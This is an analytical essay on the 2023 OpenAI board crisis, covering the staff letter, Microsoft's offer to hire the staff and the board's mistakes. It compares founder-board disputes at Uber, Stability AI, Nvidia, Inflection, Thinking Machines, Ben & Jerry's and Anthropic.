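The people who had to settle the dispute had much less money at stake. Neither the independent directors nor Altman owned shares, and even the nonprofit had only a small claim on early profits. David Schizer testified that under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to earn $275 billion to pay everyone their target returns, of which about $6 billion would go to the nonprofit.

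*Amoral Drift* identifies OpenAI's employees and Microsoft as the main "superstakeholders" in the crisis. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell, and the company carries on, but a superstakeholder also supplies something the company cannot do without, such as research skill or computing power. The chapter describes its account of the employees' and Microsoft's motives as speculative.

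Even if employees were only protecting their shares, another chief executive seems unlikely to have satisfied them in the short run, because the investors who would set the price were campaigning for Altman. But investors may have been reacting more to the chaos than to his absence, so a dismissal with a respected successor already in place might have delayed the share sale without ending it.

### Who signed the letter, and why

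Reports of how many employees signed the letter differ mainly because the number kept rising. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported about 500 signatures initially on Monday, November 20, and more than 700 by the afternoon. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported 738 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 by the end of the day. Field gives "more than 750" for the following days. The best figure is 747 of 770, or 97%, though the Associated Press (2023) could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

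The best evidence of loyalty to Altman comes from before Microsoft announced its offer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and a handful of other researchers resigned on the Friday night. Scott told colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman, "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign". Those who resigned gave up something valuable with no public promise of another job, but there were only a few of them.

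By Monday, signing the letter carried much less risk, and some who signed were plainly not devoted to Altman. Murati's name came first, although she had supplied much of the evidence against him. Sutskever signed three days after telling Altman he was fired, and said he did so to save the company. He also testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

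The letter's wording also suggests that loyalty to Altman was not the employees' only motive. They told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and complained about how the board had dismissed Altman. They also objected to the board's decision to replace Murati as interim chief executive, which would have mattered little to people who cared only about getting Altman back.

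Peer pressure probably added signatures to the letter. Hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman, and many repeated the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". By early Monday evening, only about 30 people had not signed. This evidence is circumstantial, because the list would also have grown quickly if nearly everyone agreed with the letter and needed a few hours to read it.

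Altman had some part in the staff pressure on the board. In 78 texts that he and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning, he asked her whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter". This resembles Market Basket, where a judge found that the dismissed chief executive had led the walkout, but the evidence of Altman's role is much weaker. His question about sending the letter does not show that he organized it, and in the same exchange he wrote, "i'm still willing to just walk away if that helps".

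These explanations fit together if a small group of senior researchers was loyal to Altman and Brockman, and most others did not want to stay at a company without that group. In the coordination model described earlier, a few departures can make everyone else better off leaving. If that is what happened, far fewer than 97% of staff were personally attached to Altman, but he could still cause nearly all the staff to leave.

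### Investors and Microsoft's offer to hire everyone

OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out, so they tried to persuade them to leave. By Sunday, Thrive, Microsoft, Tiger Global and others were working to reinstate Altman and replace the board, according to Mollman. They were already considering new directors, including Bret Taylor, who became chair three days later. Altman had told investors that he wanted a new board if he returned.

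Investors could make staying at OpenAI less attractive by refusing to buy shares, but only Microsoft could offer the entire staff jobs and the computers they needed to continue their work.

At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea". By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could "support Sam in whatever way is needed". On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, and the company then assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them.

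Microsoft estimated that this would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the shares they had not yet fully earned. Nadella put the figure at up to $29 billion in his trial testimony (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). Even the lower estimate is about $32 million per employee. Most employees probably did not know the amount when they signed, but a company willing to spend that much could greatly reduce their financial loss from leaving.

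Nadella testified that he was afraid of losing the team. He did not want Altman and Brockman to start a new company or join Google or Musk's xAI. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying, "We wanted to hang on to the band." In his deposition he called hiring them "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than seeing them go to Microsoft's competitors.

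His fear was reasonable. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, was also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff (Jones, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, 2023). On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that researchers would not leave for "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. That may be true, but Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff put pressure on the board whether or not he intended it to. The offer was made to keep researchers from going to Google, but it also made it much easier for them to leave OpenAI. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage.

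Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene and to Bing Gordon, a video game executive and investor, because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. He pointed out that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored it. The board was legally free to do so, but the outgoing directors were in a weak position to insist on someone whom Altman and Microsoft both opposed.

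### Why the mission gave the board a reason to yield

OpenAI's directors had no duty to make a profit, so in theory they could have let the company fail. But their mission required researchers and computers, and a board that lost both would have little influence over how anyone built AGI.

By Monday, the directors could expect one of several outcomes.

| Outcome | Who would do the work | Who would control it |
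|---|---|---|
| The board holds firm and most staff stay | OpenAI's researchers, under a successor | The nonprofit |
| The board holds firm and staff scatter | Researchers at Google, xAI, new companies and elsewhere | Several companies, none under the nonprofit |
| The board holds firm and staff join Microsoft | Much the same team, under Altman and Brockman | Microsoft, which answers to its shareholders |
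| OpenAI merges with Anthropic | Whoever stayed, under Anthropic's leaders | Whoever the merger terms put in charge |
| Altman returns | The same team, under Altman | The nonprofit, with a board he had helped choose |

Toner's remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission made the most sense if the staff would scatter. The work might then slow down, which a director who thought OpenAI was becoming dangerous could prefer to Altman's return. Once Microsoft offered to hire everyone, destroying OpenAI might not stop its work. If all 747 signers had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with 23 employees. Microsoft already had a license to the technology and ran it on its servers.

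An invented example shows how much Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff could change the board's decision. Suppose OpenAI is worth 60 to the mission under a successor if the staff stay, 20 if Altman returns, 30 if the staff scatter, because slower progress has some value, and nothing if they move to Microsoft. If staff who leave would scatter, the board should hold firm however likely they are to leave, because 60 and 30 are both more than 20. If they would go to Microsoft instead, holding firm is worth 60 multiplied by the chance that they stay, so it is the better choice only if that chance is more than one in three. With 97% of employees threatening to leave, few directors would have thought the chance was that high.

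The directors could have reached this conclusion without caring about investors' money, because Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made a mass departure both more likely and more harmful to the mission. Toner could therefore consistently believe that closing OpenAI was sometimes right and still vote to keep its staff out of Microsoft.

A director could still have raised the objection that the threat was partly a bluff. Microsoft did not want to spend $25 billion or more, and employees who moved might have lost the value of shares they had already earned. Both would have preferred Altman's return to a move, so they had reason to make the move look certain. But Microsoft had prepared the subsidiary, and if the board had wrongly dismissed the threat, it could not have reversed the result.

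The other objection is that keeping legal control was worth little if the board had just shown that it could not use that control. At Microsoft, Altman would have reported to Nadella, who could probably have dismissed him more easily than OpenAI's directors could.

The directors got something in return for giving way. Altman and Nadella had rejected an earlier proposal from D'Angelo, but Altman eventually accepted a board without himself on it, an investigation into his conduct, and Summers as a director. Smith warned Altman that "Your future would be decided by Larry" and called this "too risky". The settlement's value to the mission depended on whether the new directors would ever act against Altman.

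The directors also considered the merger with Anthropic as a way out. According to Lopatto, who covered the trial, Toner testified that they discussed making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI, and she thought this "an option worth considering". A merger might have put people the directors trusted in charge, but there is little reason to think that staff who rejected Shear would have accepted the head of a competitor.

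### How much the board's mistakes mattered

The directors gave almost no reasons, had no committed successor, and had prepared neither the staff nor Microsoft. One of the four who had voted for the dismissal then withdrew support for it. A critic could reasonably say that OpenAI's case is about a badly managed dismissal and offers little evidence about the power of chief executives in general. Whether that is right depends on what would have happened if the board had avoided each mistake, which is a matter of judgement.

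Giving detailed reasons would probably have reduced the number of signatures. Nadella testified that even he, as head of OpenAI's largest investor, could not get a clear explanation. He suspected "jealousies" and called the board's conduct "amateur city". The directors could have described specific incidents, such as the dispute over GPT-4's safety approvals, which would have let employees debate whether they justified a dismissal. But researchers as loyal as Pachocki would probably have resigned anyway, and a weak or unverified example could have backfired.

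A successor willing to defend the decision might have made the most difference. The directors told Murati the evening before the dismissal, giving her less than a day to prepare. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out, not realizing that they depended on her, and did not want to stay in the role unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati had to do this herself, by telling her team that her own complaints had helped to cause the dismissal.

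The line also describes a serious failure by the board. The directors needed Murati's public support but appointed her without first making sure they had it. If she had publicly explained on Friday afternoon why she agreed with them, many employees might have waited. The signers' complaint about her removal suggests that at least some of them could have worked under her. Instead, by Sunday night the company had a second interim chief executive, whom Murati described to Altman as "rando twitch guy".

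Talking to Microsoft earlier might have delayed its offer. Murati called Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Nadella mainly wanted the technology to keep working and the researchers not to join competitors. A successor with a credible plan for both could have given him a reason to wait. He would probably still have made the offer once senior researchers began to resign, because he feared Google and Musk regardless of who had caused the crisis.

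The board would probably have lasted a few more days if it had kept Sutskever's support. The other three did not need his vote, but his defection showed everyone that the board was losing confidence. On Monday morning Murati told Scott that the directors seemed close to resigning and mentioned that Sutskever had signed the letter. Sutskever had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plans, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). If he had spent those two days explaining the decision to researchers, he might have kept some of them.

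The directors also seem to have wavered. On the Sunday night, Altman asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if it was convinced he should go. That is his account, but the directors did negotiate over his return while claiming to stand by their decision. Employees who could see that the board might give in risked little by threatening to quit.

A board that avoided all these mistakes might well have succeeded. Its best chance was on Friday and Saturday, before Microsoft promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. By Monday, even an excellent explanation would have come too late for most of the employees who had signed the letter.

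However, Altman's power caused some of these mistakes. The directors kept the plan secret because they feared he would stop it, and they could not consult Microsoft or many executives without risking a leak. This secrecy made it harder to replace him well. It does not excuse all of the mistakes, though, because the directors of Allegro kept their plan from Klaassen for weeks and the dismissal still stood. OpenAI's directors could have prepared a fuller statement in secret and asked Murati in advance whether she would defend it.

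### The argument that mission boards yield to economic pressure

Several legal scholars think a better-prepared board would only have postponed the problem. Two weeks after the reversal, Roberto Tallarita argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that AI developers need so much cash that "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Fried and Reiter quote this as part of what they call the standard critique of mission guardians, which is that the guardians will do too little to resist the people the company depends on.

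Tallarita was applying an idea that Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had developed for listed companies. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by abandoning its social commitments. A shareholder who dislikes this may still sell, because one small holding will not decide whether the bid succeeds. Directors who want to keep control therefore abandon the commitments themselves before a bidder can. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift".

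A takeover could not have removed OpenAI's nonprofit board, so the pressure had to come from elsewhere. Gad Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2025), which Fried and Reiter also summarize, suggests three sources. Venture capitalists invest in stages and can demand changes before each payment. Large technology companies can use a startup's dependence on them as leverage. A valuable founder can also resist a focus on safety, which of the three comes closest to entrenchment.

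OpenAI's history before the dismissal supports the point about money. According to notes Murati wrote in 2022, the most-cited goal inside the company was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft wanted to see this before its next investment. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that the cap on investors' profits was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was much of a constraint.

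The argument explains how the crisis ended better than how it began. Directors who had already given in to commercial pressure would not have dismissed the man who had just made OpenAI famous. These directors tried to use their power but could not make the dismissal last. Fried and Reiter draw almost the opposite lesson, that mission guardians may do too much.

*Amoral Drift* suggests that the board's independence from investors may have made its failure more likely. With no shareholders to talk to, the directors were distant from both the employees and Microsoft, and may not have sensed how either would react. Sutskever's testimony that he had not expected employees to feel strongly fits this explanation well. A director from Thrive or Microsoft could have warned them, but might also have voted against the dismissal or told Altman about it.

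### What one case can establish

OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman and unusual freedom to use it, yet they could not keep him out for a week. This one case proves that such a right can be useless in practice, but it cannot show how often other boards would have the same problem.

The case is weaker evidence that Altman was entrenched. Murati and Shear each ran OpenAI for about two days, mostly trying to hold it together, so nobody learned whether either would have done the job better than Altman. If no available successor could have served the mission as well as he could, the board was right to take him back, and he was powerful but not entrenched.

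The evidence does not show that Altman made OpenAI depend on him to protect himself, as managers do in Shleifer and Vishny's model. He arranged much of the funding from Microsoft, and his relationship with the company later helped him return. But OpenAI needed a huge amount of computing power whoever ran it, and Sutskever testified that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer."

The board's defeat probably required both a core of researchers willing to follow Altman and a company able to employ everyone else. Microsoft had the money, the servers and a license to OpenAI's technology, and it feared losing the researchers to a competitor. Few dismissed founders have a partner like that. Separating Altman's influence from Microsoft's would require a case in which a board dismissed a popular founder and nobody offered to hire the whole staff.

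## Other companies where founders and boards clashed

In June 2017 more than 1,000 employees of Uber, the ride-hailing company, signed a petition to bring back Travis Kalanick, the co-founder who had just resigned as chief executive. No company offered to hire them all if he did not return, and he never got the job back. Uber's case is therefore a rough guide to how the OpenAI crisis might have gone without Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees.

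### Two founders who lost their investors

Kalanick had looked secure because Uber had enlarged its board from eight seats to eleven in 2016 and given him the right to fill the three new ones. He also had super-voting shares, but they did not give him a majority of the votes. Benchmark, a venture capital firm that later sued him, put his share at 16% and its own at 20%.

In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment that the company's managers had dismissed. The self-driving car company Waymo then sued Uber over trade secrets. On June 20 Benchmark and four other investors sent Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, a letter demanding that he resign, and he agreed within hours. The *New York Times* reported that the five investors together held about 40% of the votes.

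Uber had lost $2.8 billion in 2016, excluding its Chinese business, so it would need to raise money from investors again. But it still had billions in the bank, so the investors could not have quickly left it short of cash by refusing to fund it. Their votes and the prospect of a public fight in the middle of several scandals probably mattered more that week than their money.

The petition to bring Kalanick back to Uber is a weak test of what a staff revolt can do. Fewer than one in ten Uber employees signed it, compared with 97% at OpenAI, and the signers didn't threaten to leave.

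Kalanick's legal powers were supposed to protect his job as Uber's chief executive, but he still held them for months after losing it. He stayed on as a director, and in September 2017 he used his appointment rights to name two new directors without consulting the rest of the board. The directors soon agreed to abolish super-voting shares as part of an investment by the Japanese company SoftBank.

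Emad Mostaque apparently had even stronger legal protection at Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He resigned as chief executive and director in March 2024, and wrote on social media that his shares gave him a majority of the votes and control of the board, which would mean that nobody could have voted him out.

Bloomberg reported that Coatue, one of Stability AI's largest investors, wrote to the company in October 2023 calling for Mostaque's resignation. He stayed for five more months, during which the company ran short of money and several of the researchers who had developed Stable Diffusion left. In June 2024 a group of investors that included Coatue put new money into the company, which by then had a new chief executive. Mostaque said he left because he opposed the concentration of power in AI and wanted to work on decentralized systems. That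 may have been part of the reason, but a founder with full control could have decentralized Stability without leaving.

Loss of investor support may explain both departures, though the investors had different kinds of leverage. Uber's investors had votes and could wait. Stability's had few votes, but they could refuse to fund a company that was running out of cash. Their opposition was not enough to make Mostaque leave in October 2023, when his best researchers were still at the company.

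Investors also got their way at OpenAI, where they wanted the founder back. Market Basket is an exception, because employees and customers forced its chief executive's return against the wishes of the controlling shareholders. Investors seem to decide these disputes when they have the votes or when the company needs their money soon, unless the staff can do more damage faster.

### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

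NVIDIA, a much larger company whose chips most AI developers use, announced on November 12, 2026, that its founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. He had led the company for 33 years. The board made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones as the company's first chair. Huang owned less than 4% of the shares, each with one vote, so he could not replace the directors by himself.

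Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, resigned as chief executive in June 2017 after five major investors demanded that he step down. He kept his seat on the board. That August, Benchmark, one of those investors, sued him over his control of three additional board seats.

Many Nvidia employees wanted Jensen Huang back. *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (Lilly, 2026) reports more than 1,600 comments urging his return on an internal suggestion page. An open letter drew over 150,000 signatures, and its organizers said that more than 7,500 came from current employees, though Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that nobody can verify them. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees at the start of 2025, so even if all of those employee signatures were real, roughly four out of five employees had not signed. Tom's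 Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* adds that some staff opposed his return.

On November 17 Huang said he would be "honored" to come back if the board allowed it. The board replied that it had no intention of reinstating him, according to Bond and Ruwitch's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that his supporters by then included Elon Musk and President Trump.

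Nvidia's directors had several advantages over OpenAI's. They did not have to justify a dismissal, because Huang had, in Jones's words, "voluntarily resigned his positions". Their interim chief executive, Kress, also defended the transition in public, which Mira Murati never did for OpenAI's board. "Our customers and our partners are with us," Kress said, as quoted in EconoTimes' *Nvidia board rules out Huang return and searches for new CEO* (2026), adding that employees were committed. Her statements made it easier for staff to believe that their colleagues would stay, even though an interim chief executive would be expected to say such things.

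Nvidia was also selling everything it could make. Kress said the company could earn more if its suppliers provided more capacity, and it raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%, partly because suppliers were doing so. A company in that position can keep up its sales for a while after losing its founder. If Nvidia depended on Huang to choose which chips to design, the damage from losing him might take years to appear.

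Share prices give a quicker but rougher answer, because investors try to value those later years immediately. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% when trading opened on November 12 and ended the day down 4.34%, while the S&P 500 lost 0.35%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Rival chipmakers AMD and Broadcom each rose by more than 5%, apparently because investors expected them to gain some of Nvidia's future business.

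A fall of about 4% is roughly $180 billion, but it is modest for the loss of one of the world's most admired chief executives. The study of sudden deaths by Jenter and colleagues offers no clear benchmark, because Huang, at 63, is between the young founders whose deaths lowered share prices and the old ones whose deaths raised them.

The one-day figure could easily be too low, because the allegations were public before he resigned and investors may already have expected him to go. If they had put the chance of his leaving at 50%, a further fall of 4.34% would imply that losing him lowered the share price by about 8% in total. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) measures a much bigger drop over the five trading days to November 13. But that period also includes worries about the scandal itself, and EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s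 Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) reports that the shares had been falling since October amid wider doubts about AI companies' share prices.

Nvidia's board refused, at least for the first week, to take back a popular founder who was willing to return, which OpenAI's board could not do. The board of an AI developer might not be able to do the same, because Nvidia has tens of thousands of employees, a product that customers were waiting for, and no need to raise money.

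### When the staff leave

Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's about 70 employees in March 2024, along with two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI business. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before, partly from Microsoft, to build a chatbot called Pi, but Pi had attracted far fewer users than ChatGPT.

Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to its technology, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a small profit. The company kept its name and models and had a new chief executive. Its board still had full legal authority over the business, but most of the people who had built it had left.

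There is no sign that Inflection's board fought this, so the case is weak evidence about who would win a dispute. It does help in judging whether Microsoft could have absorbed OpenAI's staff. Four months after offering to hire them, Microsoft took on 70 people from Inflection. Inflection's investors had agreed to the terms, and moving 747 people over a board's objections would have been far harder. But a director who had dismissed the November offer as a pure bluff would have had to reconsider.

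Thinking Machines Lab lost senior people while its founder kept control. Murati, who started the company after leaving OpenAI, had unusually strong voting rights. On January 14, 2026, she announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. OpenAI announced almost immediately that it was hiring Zoph, co-founder Luke Metz and researcher Sam Schoenholz. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta in October 2025.

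Voting rights protect a founder against directors and shareholders, but they don't stop employees from leaving. Murati could not use hers to keep researchers who had offers from OpenAI, and Mostaque had the same problem with the creators of Stable Diffusion.

The departures also show that employees' threats to leave do not always help the founder. The OpenAI researchers who threatened to leave in 2023 wanted their chief executive back, while the people who left Thinking Machines were leaving theirs. A founder may seem to have the whole staff's loyalty only because less loyal employees have already left.

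Murati and Mostaque both lost colleagues, but only Murati kept her job. The obvious difference is that Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion in 2025, while Stability was struggling to pay for its computing. Murati's investors had also backed her so recently that they had little reason to look for someone else.

### Mission guardians at Ben & Jerry's

None of these boards had mission guardians who could override investors. Fried and Reiter say that only one company, an ice cream business, tried such an arrangement before OpenAI and Anthropic.

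Ben & Jerry's was known for its progressive politics when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. Fried and Reiter describe how Unilever, to get the deal, agreed to share power with an independent board. Unilever owned all the shares, appointed the chief executive, and controlled finance and operations. Nine of the board's eleven seats belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by each other. These directors were responsible for the company's social mission and its brand. For example, they could stop the chief executive from licensing the Ben & Jerry's name if they reasonably thought this would damage the brand's integrity.

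They were insulated from investors in much the same way as OpenAI's directors were in 2023, but unlike those directors, they had no right to dismiss the chief executive.

For about twenty years, Unilever and the directors kept their arguments private. The directors sometimes won. By their account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 after they objected that the closure would devastate the local economy.

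The arrangement broke down over Israel. The directors wanted to stop the company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, from selling in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 they told management to plan for this, and in October the parties amended the license to cover only the State of Israel. Zinger kept selling in the territories because Israeli law forbids businesses from refusing customers based on where they live.

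On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not agreed to this and gave NBC their own statement. Although the decision not to renew was theirs, they did not control how it was announced because they did not run the company's operations.

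Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, an activist investor got involved, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave Zinger what he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories permanently. In 2025 it moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter think the same happened at OpenAI. They accept the standard critique that guardians may do too little, but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot replace them, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity.

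The evidence about the mission at Ben & Jerry's is strong. The directors turned a license that would have expired into a permanent right to sell. The sales had been going on since the late 1980s, so the directors only lost a chance to end them, but that is still a heavy defeat.

The harm to investors is harder to measure. Fried and Reiter write that during the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But Unilever also had troubles unrelated to Ben & Jerry's at the time. Its shares fell sharply in January 2022, when shareholders learned that it had tried to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK for about £50 billion.

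OpenAI is a weaker example of double trouble. Its investors had a terrible weekend, but the employees' share sale closed within three months, at a much higher valuation than the year before. As for the mission, Fried and Reiter point out that Murati, Ilya Sutskever and other reportedly safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing companies, and say that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". They may be right, but Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and might well have left even if the directors had done nothing.

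Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Most of the argument rests on public documents, so his role is no reason to reject it.

In *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, a New York University student note, van den Hoek (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the same ice cream company. She found that formal control rights, such as the independent directors' control over their own seats, were "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the mission, while contractual promises about the company's behavior protected it much less. In her view, capped returns like those OpenAI offered its investors also gave little practical protection.

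Her note appeared in spring 2025, and events later that year weakened its case. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder of Ben & Jerry's, resigned in September, saying the company had lost its independence. In December, Reuters reported that the company had removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and set new term limits. Fried and Reiter mention that most of the independent directors have since left, and that one of the lawsuits was ongoing in May 2026.

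Still, self-appointed directors kept their seats for 25 years inside a company whose owner had come to see them as reckless. Few contractual promises last that long, so van den Hoek was right about the seats. Fried and Reiter are right that the seats did not let the directors get what they wanted, because Unilever controlled operations and could give away the Israeli business or get rid of the whole company. The two sides disagree less than it seems, and van den Hoek herself thinks the decision to sell to Unilever in 2000 "sealed its fate".

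Staff pressure also failed to protect Ben & Jerry's mission. Some employees walked out in protest after Unilever removed the company's chief executive, David Stever, in March 2025, but he did not return. Unilever owned the factories, the recipes and the brand, and an ice cream company can replace its staff more easily than a research laboratory can.

Two companies are limited evidence for a general rule about guardians. Fried and Reiter contrast them with Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which also have investors and answer to a trust or foundation. They attribute the relative peace at those companies to missions that rarely conflict with profit. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the danger comes from the conflict between mission and profit at least as much as from the guardians' protected seats. A board without guardians would avoid open conflict mainly by putting profit ahead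 of the mission.

### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up government business on principle, a decision that seems to have come from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Amodei refused to drop restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

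Andrew Muchin Goldblatt compares OpenAI and Anthropic in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026), whose abstract appeared on LexBlog. He writes that OpenAI did not visibly resist, although it had the industry's most elaborate arrangements for protecting its mission. Anthropic's were less elaborate, he writes, but its leader was willing to risk the company. He attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

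Part of Goldblatt's explanation is that formal safeguards work only when something triggers them. A board with a veto over major transactions can use it only when management proposes one. Steady commercial pressure may never produce a decision that reaches the board, a government can make demands that no private company can refuse, and a chief executive can act before consulting anyone else. Goldblatt still sees some use in formal structure because it can make a failure visible and costly, and so help regulators respond.

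His conclusion complicates the case for stronger boards. If Anthropic's restrictions survived because of Amodei, a board that could easily replace him might have endangered the mission, since nervous investors with enough votes could have installed someone more accommodating. But the protection would disappear if Amodei left or changed his mind, and nobody outside the company could do much about it.

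But the comparison does not separate conviction from corporate form as cleanly as Goldblatt suggests. Investors had limited means of removing Amodei because a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic chose some of its directors. A chief executive with that security can act on conviction more easily than one who may lose the job within days. The companies' circumstances also differed, since Anthropic was defending terms it already had while OpenAI was negotiating new ones. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement included limits on the same two uses. If those limits were as strong as he claimed, OpenAI had less to resist.

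The episode also bears on Fried and Reiter's prediction that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because competitors will take whatever business they turn down. OpenAI took the business almost at once, although its guardians had stronger legal protection from investors than those at the company that turned it down.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who held the votes | Who controlled money and staff | Result |
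|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017 | Split between founder and investors | Investors had future funding; few staff backed the founder's return | Founder resigned and an outsider took over |
| Stability AI, 2024 | Founder, by his own account | Investors withheld support; key researchers had left | Founder resigned |
| Inflection, 2024 | Not public | Microsoft hired most of the staff | The company survived without its team |
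| Thinking Machines, 2026 | Founder | Founder had money; competitors could hire staff | Co-founders left and the founder stayed |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2021–2026 | Unilever held the shares; guardians held most board seats | Unilever | Guardians lost the dispute, and later most of them left |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Founders, investors and a trust | The government was an important customer | Chief executive refused its demands and stayed |
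| Nvidia, 2026 | Ordinary shareholders | The company funded itself; many staff wanted the founder back | Founder resigned and the board refused to reinstate him |

Kalanick, Mostaque and Huang all resigned, so none of the boards in the table formally dismissed a founder. Boards may be stronger than a count of dismissals suggests, because a founder who expects to lose has good reason to resign first. Resignations also make each case harder to interpret, since the founder could have faced anything from a free choice to an ultimatum.

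These cases are famous, so they aren't a representative sample. News coverage rarely includes founders who leave amicably or boards that are too afraid to confront a founder. Journalists also learn about most disputes from the participants, and the winners usually have more opportunities to explain what happened.

The seven cases differ in at least seven ways, so almost any explanation will fit them. Uber and Nvidia, for instance, both lost a founder whom some of the staff wanted back, and no company offered to hire everyone. This doesn't show that OpenAI's board would have won without Microsoft, because Uber and Nvidia also differed from OpenAI in other ways. Both were in the middle of scandals, employed many thousands of people, and sold something that did not depend on a few hundred researchers coming to work.

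## OpenAI since the reinstatement: new legal powers and who uses them

Ten months after Altman returned to OpenAI, news broke that he planned to remove the business from the nonprofit board's control and receive shares worth billions of dollars, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its control, largely because the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. It still chooses every director of the company. But nearly all of its own directors joined after Altman's return, and all but two of them also sit on the company's board.

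### The rebuilt board

The November 2023 settlement created a three-member board of Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Altman rejoined in March 2024, after WilmerHale finished its review. By mid-2026 Summers had left, and OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors. Besides Taylor, D'Angelo and Altman, they were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

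In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the banks Nubank and BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that both banks are customers large enough that OpenAI profiles them on its website.

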